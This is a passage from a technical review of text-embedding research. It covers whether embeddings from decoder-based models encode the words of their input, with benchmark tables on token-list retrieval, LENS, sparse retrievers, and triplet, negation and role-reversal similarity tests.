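Nie and colleagues tested LLM2Vec and GritLM, two embedders built on decoder-only models. They replaced each embedding with its aligned tokens rather than adding words to it. For each document, they kept the top $K$ tokens of the readout, with their scores as weights, and set all other weights to zero. For each query, they took the query's own tokens and added the top $M$ tokens from its readout. A document's score is the sum of its weights for the tokens it shares with this expanded query.

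They tried 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 for $K$ and 25, 50, 75 and 100 for $M$. The four collections are FiQA (questions about finance), NFCorpus (medical questions), SciFact (scientific claims to check against abstracts) and ArguAna (arguments for which the program must find a counterargument). The table gives nDCG@10 and the share of the dense score that the token lists retain.

| Collection | LLM2Vec, embeddings | LLM2Vec, token lists | GritLM, embeddings | GritLM, token lists | BM25 | SPLADEv2 |
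|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 0.531 | 0.404 (76%) | 0.600 | 0.457 (76%) | 0.236 | 0.336 |
| NFCorpus | 0.393 | 0.326 (83%) | 0.409 | 0.336 (82%) | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| SciFact | 0.789 | 0.669 (85%) | 0.792 | 0.703 (89%) | 0.665 | 0.693 |
| ArguAna | 0.575 | 0.481 (84%) | 0.632 | 0.526 (83%) | 0.315 | 0.479 |

Nie and colleagues summarize this as keeping 80% of the embedder's performance. That is accurate as an average, but the figure is below 80% for both embedders on FiQA.

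### How much the 80% owes to the listed tokens

BM25, which matches words without an embedder, already does well on some of these collections. It reaches 83% of LLM2Vec's dense score on NFCorpus and 84% on SciFact, practically the same as the token lists. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a BM25 score of 0.686 on SciFact with constants tuned to each collection, above LLM2Vec's 0.669. FiQA and ArguAna provide stronger evidence for the lists, because BM25 reaches only 44% and 55% of LLM2Vec's dense score on them.

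Nie and colleagues also write that their method outperforms SPLADEv2. GritLM's lists score higher than SPLADEv2 on all four collections, though by only 0.002 on NFCorpus, while LLM2Vec's lists score lower on NFCorpus and SciFact. SPLADE-v3, a later version from 2024, scores 0.374, 0.357, 0.710 and 0.509 on the four collections in Clavié and colleagues' table. It scores higher than LLM2Vec's lists on every collection except FiQA, and higher than GritLM's on NFCorpus and SciFact.

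The size of the lists is a bigger problem for the idea that a text is worth "several tokens". Mistral, the backbone of both embedders, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so even the shortest list, with 1,000 tokens, covers 3% of it. A scientific abstract of a few hundred words can't contain 1,000 distinct tokens, so most of the tokens in its list must come from outside the text. A full set of scores can determine the embedding. Similarly, 1,000 scores can fix it along up to 1,000 of its 4,096 dimensions, and 3,000 scores along up to 3,000, so a list this long contains much of the embedding in another form.

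The scoring rule points the same way. If a document kept all its tokens, its score for an expanded query $\tilde T_q$ would be

$$\sum_{t \in \tilde T_q} u_t \cdot h_d = \Big(\sum_{t \in \tilde T_q} u_t\Big) \cdot h_d$$

where $h_d$ is the document's embedding. This is dense retrieval with the original document vector. Only the query vector has changed, to a sum of the rows for the query's words and up to 100 aligned tokens. The limit $K$ changes the calculation by setting the document's lower-ranked tokens to zero, and Nie and colleagues found that its exact value hardly mattered.

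The tokenizer supplies the query's own words without using the embedder. The smallest $M$ was 25, so we can't compare the results with a query that has only its literal words, or with one that has only aligned tokens. Performance mostly rose as $M$ increased, which shows that the aligned tokens contribute something. It peaked at $M = 75$ for FiQA and NFCorpus and was still rising at $M = 100$ for the other two collections.

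Nie and colleagues chose the best of the twelve settings using the test results, since two of the collections have no separate validation data. This makes the reported scores too high, though probably not by much, because $K$ had little effect on them.

They estimate that with $K = 1{,}000$ and $M = 100$, comparing a query with the documents takes 13.4% of the arithmetic of a dense comparison, excluding the computation needed to embed the query. The saving in storage is smaller, because each entry needs both a token number and a weight. A thousand entries take 2,000 numbers, about half as many as the embedding, and 3,000 entries take more numbers than the embedding does.

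Despite these problems, the test measures whether a relevant document's embedding gives the query's tokens higher scores than the embeddings of thousands of other documents do, which overlap counts don't measure. On FiQA and ArguAna, the readout beats BM25 by a wide margin. A test with ten tokens per document and no literal query words would show how much a short list can do, but the shortest document list in the study has 1,000 tokens.

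The PromptReps method allows a closer comparison because it uses one vector in both ways. It uses a prompt like PromptEOL's, then takes the resulting hidden state as the dense embedding and that state's vocabulary readout as the sparse one. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites results for it on MS MARCO, measured by the average reciprocal rank of the first relevant passage. The dense version scored 41.86 and the sparse version 34.15, or 82% of the dense score.

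### Embeddings made of token clusters

Lei and colleagues' own embedder, LENS, produces embeddings in which each number is the weight of a group of related vocabulary tokens.

Two texts about the same word can put their weight on different variants of it, such as "What" and "what", which also affects overlap counts. LENS addresses this problem by using k-means clustering to group nearby rows of Mistral-7B's unembedding matrix. It then replaces the 32,000 rows with the centres of 4,000 or 8,000 clusters. One cluster contains "review", "Review", "reviews" and "reviewed", and another contains "quickly", "rapid", "rapidly" and "swift".

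The rest of the method resembles SPLADE. The model computes a score for each cluster at every position, applies the same logarithm and keeps the maximum. Lei and colleagues used bidirectional attention and trained the model contrastively. They used the data and settings of BGE-en-ICL, a dense embedder with the same backbone, so the comparison between the two models is unusually well controlled.

| Embedder | Numbers per text | MTEB, 56 tasks | MTEB retrieval, 15 tasks | AIR-Bench, 8 tasks |
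|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-en-ICL (dense) | 4,096 | 71.24 | 61.67 | 52.93 |
| LENS-4000 | 4,000 | 71.22 | 60.76 | 50.28 |
| LENS-8000 | 8,000 | 71.63 | 61.86 | 52.75 |

At nearly equal size, LENS-4000 matches the dense embedder across MTEB but is behind on retrieval, especially on AIR-Bench, which tests retrieval on material that doesn't overlap with MTEB. LENS-8000 is about level with the dense embedder but uses almost twice as many numbers. Lei and colleagues write that LENS-8000 wins in six of MTEB's seven task categories, but their table shows five, because the dense embedder is ahead on both classification and summarization.

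In smaller training runs, fewer clusters generally gave better results, and even 2,000 clusters beat the original vocabulary. A cluster that contains both "rapid" and "swift" has one weight for both, so it can't record which word the author used. The embeddings improved despite losing some of these distinctions, which bears on whether good embeddings need to keep particular words. The result doesn't prove that the distinctions are useless, because clustering also merges spelling variants and leaves the model fewer weights to learn.

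LENS shows that a vector organized by vocabulary can replace a dense one if it is trained to, but it doesn't show that ordinary embedders arrange their vectors this way. The contrastive loss doesn't force a cluster's weight to represent the words in that cluster, though the paper's examples suggest that it usually does. For "causes of hypoxia in adults", the top five clusters include those for "adult", "cause" and "oxygen". For "weather in lisbon april", they include "Portuguese", "weather" and "spring", but also "bon", a piece of "Lisbon". Some high-ranking clusters resemble a piece of a query word only in spelling, such as "tuple" for a query about tutoring and "anger" for one about a hangar.

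Lei and colleagues also tested retrieval with only the largest weights kept in each LENS-4000 embedding. The score fell from 60.76 to 60.01 with 768 weights and to 57.19 with 256. A list of 256 clusters therefore kept 94% of the score, while Nie and colleagues' lists of at least 1,000 tokens kept about 80%. The benchmarks differ in part, but a gap like this would be expected if training for this format concentrates the useful information in the top entries.

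Joining the LENS-8000 and BGE-en-ICL embeddings end to end raised the retrieval score to 63.00, above either one alone. Lei and colleagues see this as evidence that the two kinds of embedding complement each other, but they don't report a combination of two dense embedders for comparison, and combining any two separately trained models often helps.

### Sparse retrievers built on decoders

Developers can save storage by indexing text by its words instead of dense embeddings. According to *CSplade* (2025), a dense index of the MS MARCO passages made with Llama-2-7B takes 135 gigabytes, while a BM25 index takes 2.6. Sparse retrievers built on language models try to keep the smaller, searchable format without losing accuracy.

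*Mistral-SPLADE* (2024), an early attempt, combined Echo's repeated text with SPLADE-style training of the Mistral model. Lei and colleagues report that it still did worse than dense embedders such as LLM2Vec. *LACONIC* (2026) closed most of that gap, using Llama 3 models of one, three and eight billion parameters. It first adapted them to attention in both directions with loosely matched training pairs, then trained them on carefully chosen difficult examples. The largest scored 60.2 on MTEB's retrieval tasks and was 15th on the leaderboard in February 2026. *Aligning LLMs with Sparse Retrieval via Adaptive Sparse Supervision* (2026) trained a language model to match SPLADE's vocabulary weights.

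Without such training, language models are poor sparse retrievers. *Leveraging Decoder Architectures For Learned Sparse Retrieval* finds that these models' token lists add unsuitable words to a text and miss useful ones. The trained models' success is therefore evidence that the vocabulary can work as a format for embeddings, but it is weak evidence about which words an ordinary embedding contains.

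### Words in the token vectors but not in the search results

Clavié and colleagues tested whether a dense retriever's hidden states, before pooling, contain word information that the final similarity score doesn't use. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each state with a few learned features and reconstructs the state from them. It had 32,768 features, with 16 active for each token. They summed each feature's activity over the text, took the square root, and ran BM25 with features in place of words. They kept the retriever frozen and trained the autoencoder without retrieval data.

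For Contriever, a BERT-based retriever, average nDCG@10 on BEIR rose from 0.415 with its normal embeddings to 0.474 with the features. For the stronger Nomic embedder, it rose only from 0.521 to 0.526. The same procedure applied to BERT without retrieval training scored 0.245, so the useful features depend on that training.

The difference was far larger on LIMIT, a benchmark that is easy for word matching but very hard for single embeddings. The table shows the share of relevant documents among the first 20 results.

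| Method | Relevant documents found on LIMIT |
|---|---|
| BM25 on words | 94.9% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 66.5% |
| Contriever, features of its token states | 51.0% |
| Contriever, normal embeddings | 2.7% |

Clavié and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro sort the features into types and checked 500 of its labels by hand. About a third were lexical, such as a feature for the word "bridge" in any context. A tenth covered narrow meanings, such as "buy" together with "purchase", and most of the rest covered broad topics.

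They take the LIMIT result as a sign that single-vector retrievers are weak because of how they score documents. But the comparison changes both the scoring method and its input, since the features come from all the token states, whereas the normal score uses only the pooled vector. Pooling may have destroyed the information about words, or the pooled vector may still contain it in a form that cosine similarity can't use. Clavié and colleagues mention an earlier method that extracted features from the pooled embeddings instead and performed substantially worse at retrieval than the embeddings themselves. Information lost in pooling could explain that result, but so could a poor feature extractor.

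Contriever is also one of the small models in which Nie and colleagues found no alignment with the words of the text, but its token states support word matching well enough to find half of the relevant documents on LIMIT. A model can therefore have an unreadable token list and still keep many of the words up to its last layer. How many of them remain after pooling is an open question.

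## Similarity tests: shared words against shared meaning

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so any token list has the same number of matches with both, and counting matches can't show which sentence an embedding came from. An embedding could also keep every word without encoding who was bitten.

A sum of word vectors has this gap because it is the same whatever order the words are in. Such sums can still be close to real embeddings. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) added the separate embeddings of "red" and "ball". The sum was almost as close to the embedding of "red ball" as the embedding of "red-colored ball" was. For the Google and Mistral models, the sum was closer than the embedding of "ball is red-colored", which has the same meaning as "red ball". But word order matters little for "red ball", since nobody needs to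 distinguish it from "ball red". A harder test uses texts with nearly the same words but different meanings.

### The triplet test

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared embeddings of three texts at a time: an anchor $a$, a paraphrase $p$ with the same meaning, and a distractor $q$ that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. An embedder passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. For a set $\mathcal{T}$ of triplets, the success rate at layer $\ell$ is

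$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(a,p,q)\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\delta_\ell(a,p) < \min\{\delta_\ell(a,q),\ \delta_\ell(p,q)\}\,\big]$$

Here $\delta_\ell$ is the distance between two embeddings after both are scaled to length one. Its square is $2 - 2\cos$, so a smaller distance means a higher cosine. If the three distances came in random order, a third of the triplets would pass. A pass rate below one third means that the shared words make the embeddings do worse than chance.

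The triplets come from two datasets. CounterFact consists of unfinished factual statements, and its distractors name a different person or thing. SugarCrepe++ consists of image captions, which Rizwan and colleagues used without the images. Its distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or two attributes.

| Type of distractor | Anchor | Distractor | Paraphrase |
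|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Justin Fleming was originally from | Andrew Durante is originally from | Justin Fleming was native to |
| Attribute replaced | People standing near a table with open pizza boxes | The anchor with "closed" in place of "open" | Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes |
| Relation replaced | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building | The building contains the parked motorcycle |
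| Objects swapped | A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake | A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake | The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon |

In the last row, the anchor and the distractor have exactly the same words. Plain word-count vectors would fail here, because they would give that pair a cosine of 1 and the anchor and the paraphrase only 0.79.

The test used 125,000 triplets from CounterFact and the 4,752 items of SugarCrepe++. Rizwan and colleagues applied it to every layer of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and to every layer of two trained embedders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. KaLM is a Gemma 3 model modified to use bidirectional attention. They tried both mean pooling and the last token's state.

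### Names are easy, relations are hard

The trained embedders were nearly perfect on CounterFact, but matching words could be enough for this, because the anchor and the paraphrase share a name that the distractor lacks. An embedder that weighted rare words heavily and ignored word order would also pass. The result fits the token lists, where names and other nouns are prominent.

On SugarCrepe++, the same embedders did best when the change affected the caption's main object. They struggled when only an attribute changed, such as colour or size, or only a relation, such as who does what to whom or where something is. Rizwan and colleagues plot these rates across layers rather than giving exact figures.

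They suggest that contrastive training lets a model rely on the easiest difference between texts. This can happen because the contrastive loss becomes very small once that difference separates the texts. With a temperature of 0.05, a match at a cosine of 0.8 and one non-matching text at 0.3, the loss is only about 0.00005. If the non-matching texts are mostly about other subjects, the model can reach this loss by separating subjects, and training then does almost nothing to separate two captions that differ in who holds the spoon.

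The unadapted language models did worse, including on CounterFact. Mean pooling generally worked better than using the last token's state, and the instruction-tuned versions outperformed the pretrained ones only in the later layers. Even in those layers, failures on SugarCrepe++ were still common.

Shared words can also distort automatic scores of summaries. For each of 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a text that reused the document's words but was about something else. BERTScore, which compares individual token vectors instead of pooled embeddings, scored the unrelated text at least as high as the real summary for 64% of the documents.

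### Word identity from layer to layer

One possible cause of these failures is that word identity dominates the hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer to identify the input token from the hidden state at its position:

$$z_{\ell,j} = W_\ell\, h_{\ell,j} + b_\ell$$

Each row of the model's input embedding matrix is the vector for one token. The probe picks the row with the highest cosine similarity to $z_{\ell,j}$. A penalty keeps $W_\ell$ near the identity matrix to limit how much the probe transforms the state.

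Accuracy in identifying tokens was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The layers where tokens were hardest to identify also had the most failures on the triplet test, so easily readable words can't fully explain the failures. Scores on several kinds of MTEB task, including retrieval and sentence similarity, dipped in the same layers. The middle layers seem to have weakened the token's identity before organizing the meaning of the sentence.

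These probes read the state at a single position, not a pooled embedding. In "A jockey riding a horse.", the probe at "horse" succeeds if it identifies "horse" from the state there. An embedding taken from the last token contains only the state at the full stop. The probe there succeeds if it identifies the full stop, so its success doesn't show whether that state also contains "horse". Mean pooling averages the states at all positions, and a word that is easy to identify at its own position may be hard to identify from the average.

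The drop near the end also does not prove that an embedding has lost the words of its input, because the last layers of a causal model prepare to predict the next token. Some information about a word may remain at its own position or at later ones.

### Dictionary forms and word endings

Li and Subramani also probed single positions, in models not trained to produce embeddings. Their probes predicted both a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on English and their selectivity, which is that accuracy minus the accuracy on random labels.

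| Model and property | Accuracy at the first, middle and last layer | Selectivity at the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, dictionary form | 0.92, 0.77, 0.78 | −0.01, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inflection | 0.92, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.06, 0.54, 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dictionary form | 0.86, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.00, 0.15, 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, inflection | 0.91, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.04, 0.48, 0.50 |

A word's dictionary form is harder to read in deeper layers, while its inflection stays easy to read. A similar pattern appeared during the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia, where accuracy on dictionary forms fell over time but accuracy on inflection started high and rose slightly.

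Li and Subramani conclude that models keep grammatical features but lose some word identity to form compact states that are useful for prediction. They acknowledge that the results could also arise because dictionary forms far outnumber inflections, which makes them harder to identify. Rare words also account for most of the errors.

Selectivity for dictionary forms is a little further from zero than they describe. After the first layer, their English linear probes mostly reach 0.1 to 0.18. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe also predicted 68% of the random labels correctly, which suggests that the state still held enough information to identify many word forms.

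The inflection result also affects how to count overlap. Matching by lemma treats "parrot" and "parrots" as the same word, although these models' hidden states clearly distinguish singular from plural.

### Negation

Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its words in place. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested three decoder-based embedders on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark that combines negation with antonyms. The embedder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. For example, it should place "the door is not open" closer to "the door is closed" than to "the door is open".

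| Embedder | Backbone | Correct | Correct after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | Mistral-7B | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Qwen2-7B | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.0% | 72.3% |

The last column shows the effect of giving some coordinates of the embeddings more weight in the comparison. Without this weighting, all three embedders do better than guessing, but two of them choose the wrong sentence more than 40% of the time. A large decoder does not guarantee better results, since eight much smaller BERT-type embedders averaged 59.2% accuracy.

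Some of the weakness may come from the backbones. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models give a negated question the same answer as the original in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested role reversal in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an eight-billion-parameter decoder. None had training as an embedder. For the decoders, the embedding was the hidden state at the full stop. They compared 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with three variants:

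- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same words but reverses the roles.
- "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles and most of the words.
- "The attorney rescued the writer" keeps the roles and the sentence structure but replaces the nouns and the verb.

All four models placed the reversed sentence closest to the original, the passive sentence second and the sentence with synonyms third. For Llama 2, the reversed sentence was closer than the passive one in an estimated 77% to 91% of cases. Human raters judged the passive sentence and the one with synonyms about equally similar to the original, and both more similar than the reversed one.

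Denning and colleagues attribute the models' ranking mainly to sentence structure, because the reversed sentence is active like the original. But the reversed sentence also has exactly the same words as the original, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by". The sentence with synonyms has the same structure and roles as the original, yet it came last, so shared words must have had a strong effect of their own.

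### Missing from the vector or outweighed

An embedding can fail a similarity test because the vector lacks the information, or because the part of the vector that contains it has little effect on the cosine.

Suppose the embeddings of two sentences with reversed roles are $c + r$ and $c - r$, where $c$ represents their shared words and topic and $r$ represents the roles. If $c$ has length 1, $r$ has length 0.1 and the two are perpendicular, the cosine between the sentences is

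$$\frac{1 - 0.01}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose a paraphrase of the first sentence has the embedding $c + r + w$. The vector $w$ comes from the different wording, has length 0.4 and is perpendicular to $c$ and $r$. The paraphrase's cosine with the first sentence is 0.93, lower than the reversed sentence's, so the embedder fails the triplet test. The sign of the component along $r$ still identifies the roles without error. If we multiply that component by ten before comparing, the reversed sentence's cosine falls to 0 and the paraphrase's rises to 0.96. The embedder then passes the test, although we have added no information.

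Cao's reweighting works in the same way. For a text $t$, its paraphrase $p$ and its negated version $n$, all scaled to length one, coordinate $k$ contributes

$$v_k = t_k p_k - t_k n_k$$

to the advantage of the paraphrase over the negation. Cao averages this contribution over the training examples to get $\bar v_k$, divides all the averages by the largest, and multiplies coordinate $k$ by a weight proportional to $e^{a \bar v_k}$, where $a$ sets the strength. The embedder itself doesn't change. On SemAntoNeg, 200 training examples raised the average for the three decoder-based embedders from 65% to 77%, and 1,000 examples gave practically the same result.

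Reweighting can't add information to a vector, so the embeddings must already have contained information that plain cosine similarity underused. Some of it may be specific to the benchmark, because the training and test examples came from the same source. When Cao learned the weights from a different collection that used simple negations, the BERT-type embedders improved on SemAntoNeg by only about two points.

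More generally, cosine can be a poor guide to what vectors contain. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared two ways of embedding a sentence with BERT-type models: averaging the token states and using the state at a special token. In Electra, the two vectors were almost perpendicular, yet linear probes did about equally well on both in tests of word forms, grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, the vectors were close together, but the probes' results differed considerably.

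Some evidence on roles points the other way. Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers to decide from the hidden states whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, using sentences such as "The man gave the woman the milk" in twelve grammatical forms. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single attention head in BERT reached 79%, so BERT does represent the roles, but little of this information seems to reach the hidden states in a form that a linear classifier can use. A nonlinear classifier might find more.

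None of these role tests used a trained embedder. Some trained embedders do store word order, since a decoder can reconstruct short passages exactly from GTR embeddings and couldn't order the words so reliably without that information. For Qwen3 Embedding, where exact reconstructions were rare, the most direct test would be to train a classifier on its pooled vectors to predict who holds the spoon, then try it on captions with new nouns.

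### When shared words help a search

A sentence and its negation should sometimes be close together. Someone who searches for "Does coffee cause dehydration?" needs a page explaining that coffee does not cause dehydration. An embedder that places the question and the page close together finds the right page, even though it would fail a test of paraphrases. Cao argues that retrieval and topic modelling depend more on topic than on negation, and that training an embedder to separate negated sentences could harm these uses.

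Adding word information to DPR's embeddings improved retrieval most on questions about named people and places. DPR's failures on these questions had coincided with low rankings for the name tokens. The sensitivity to names that makes CounterFact easy is therefore useful for search.

This defence doesn't cover every search. A search for companies that Microsoft bought should not return companies that bought shares in Microsoft, or the reverse. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a test by Weller and colleagues in which models must rank documents that differ only by negation. The documents all contain the same topic words, so those words don't help a model rank them.

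Cao handles the conflict by using the new weights only for tasks that depend on negation and the original embedding for everything else. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, where topic matters most, the new weights lowered the BERT-type embedders' agreement with human similarity ratings by only about one point on a 100-point scale.
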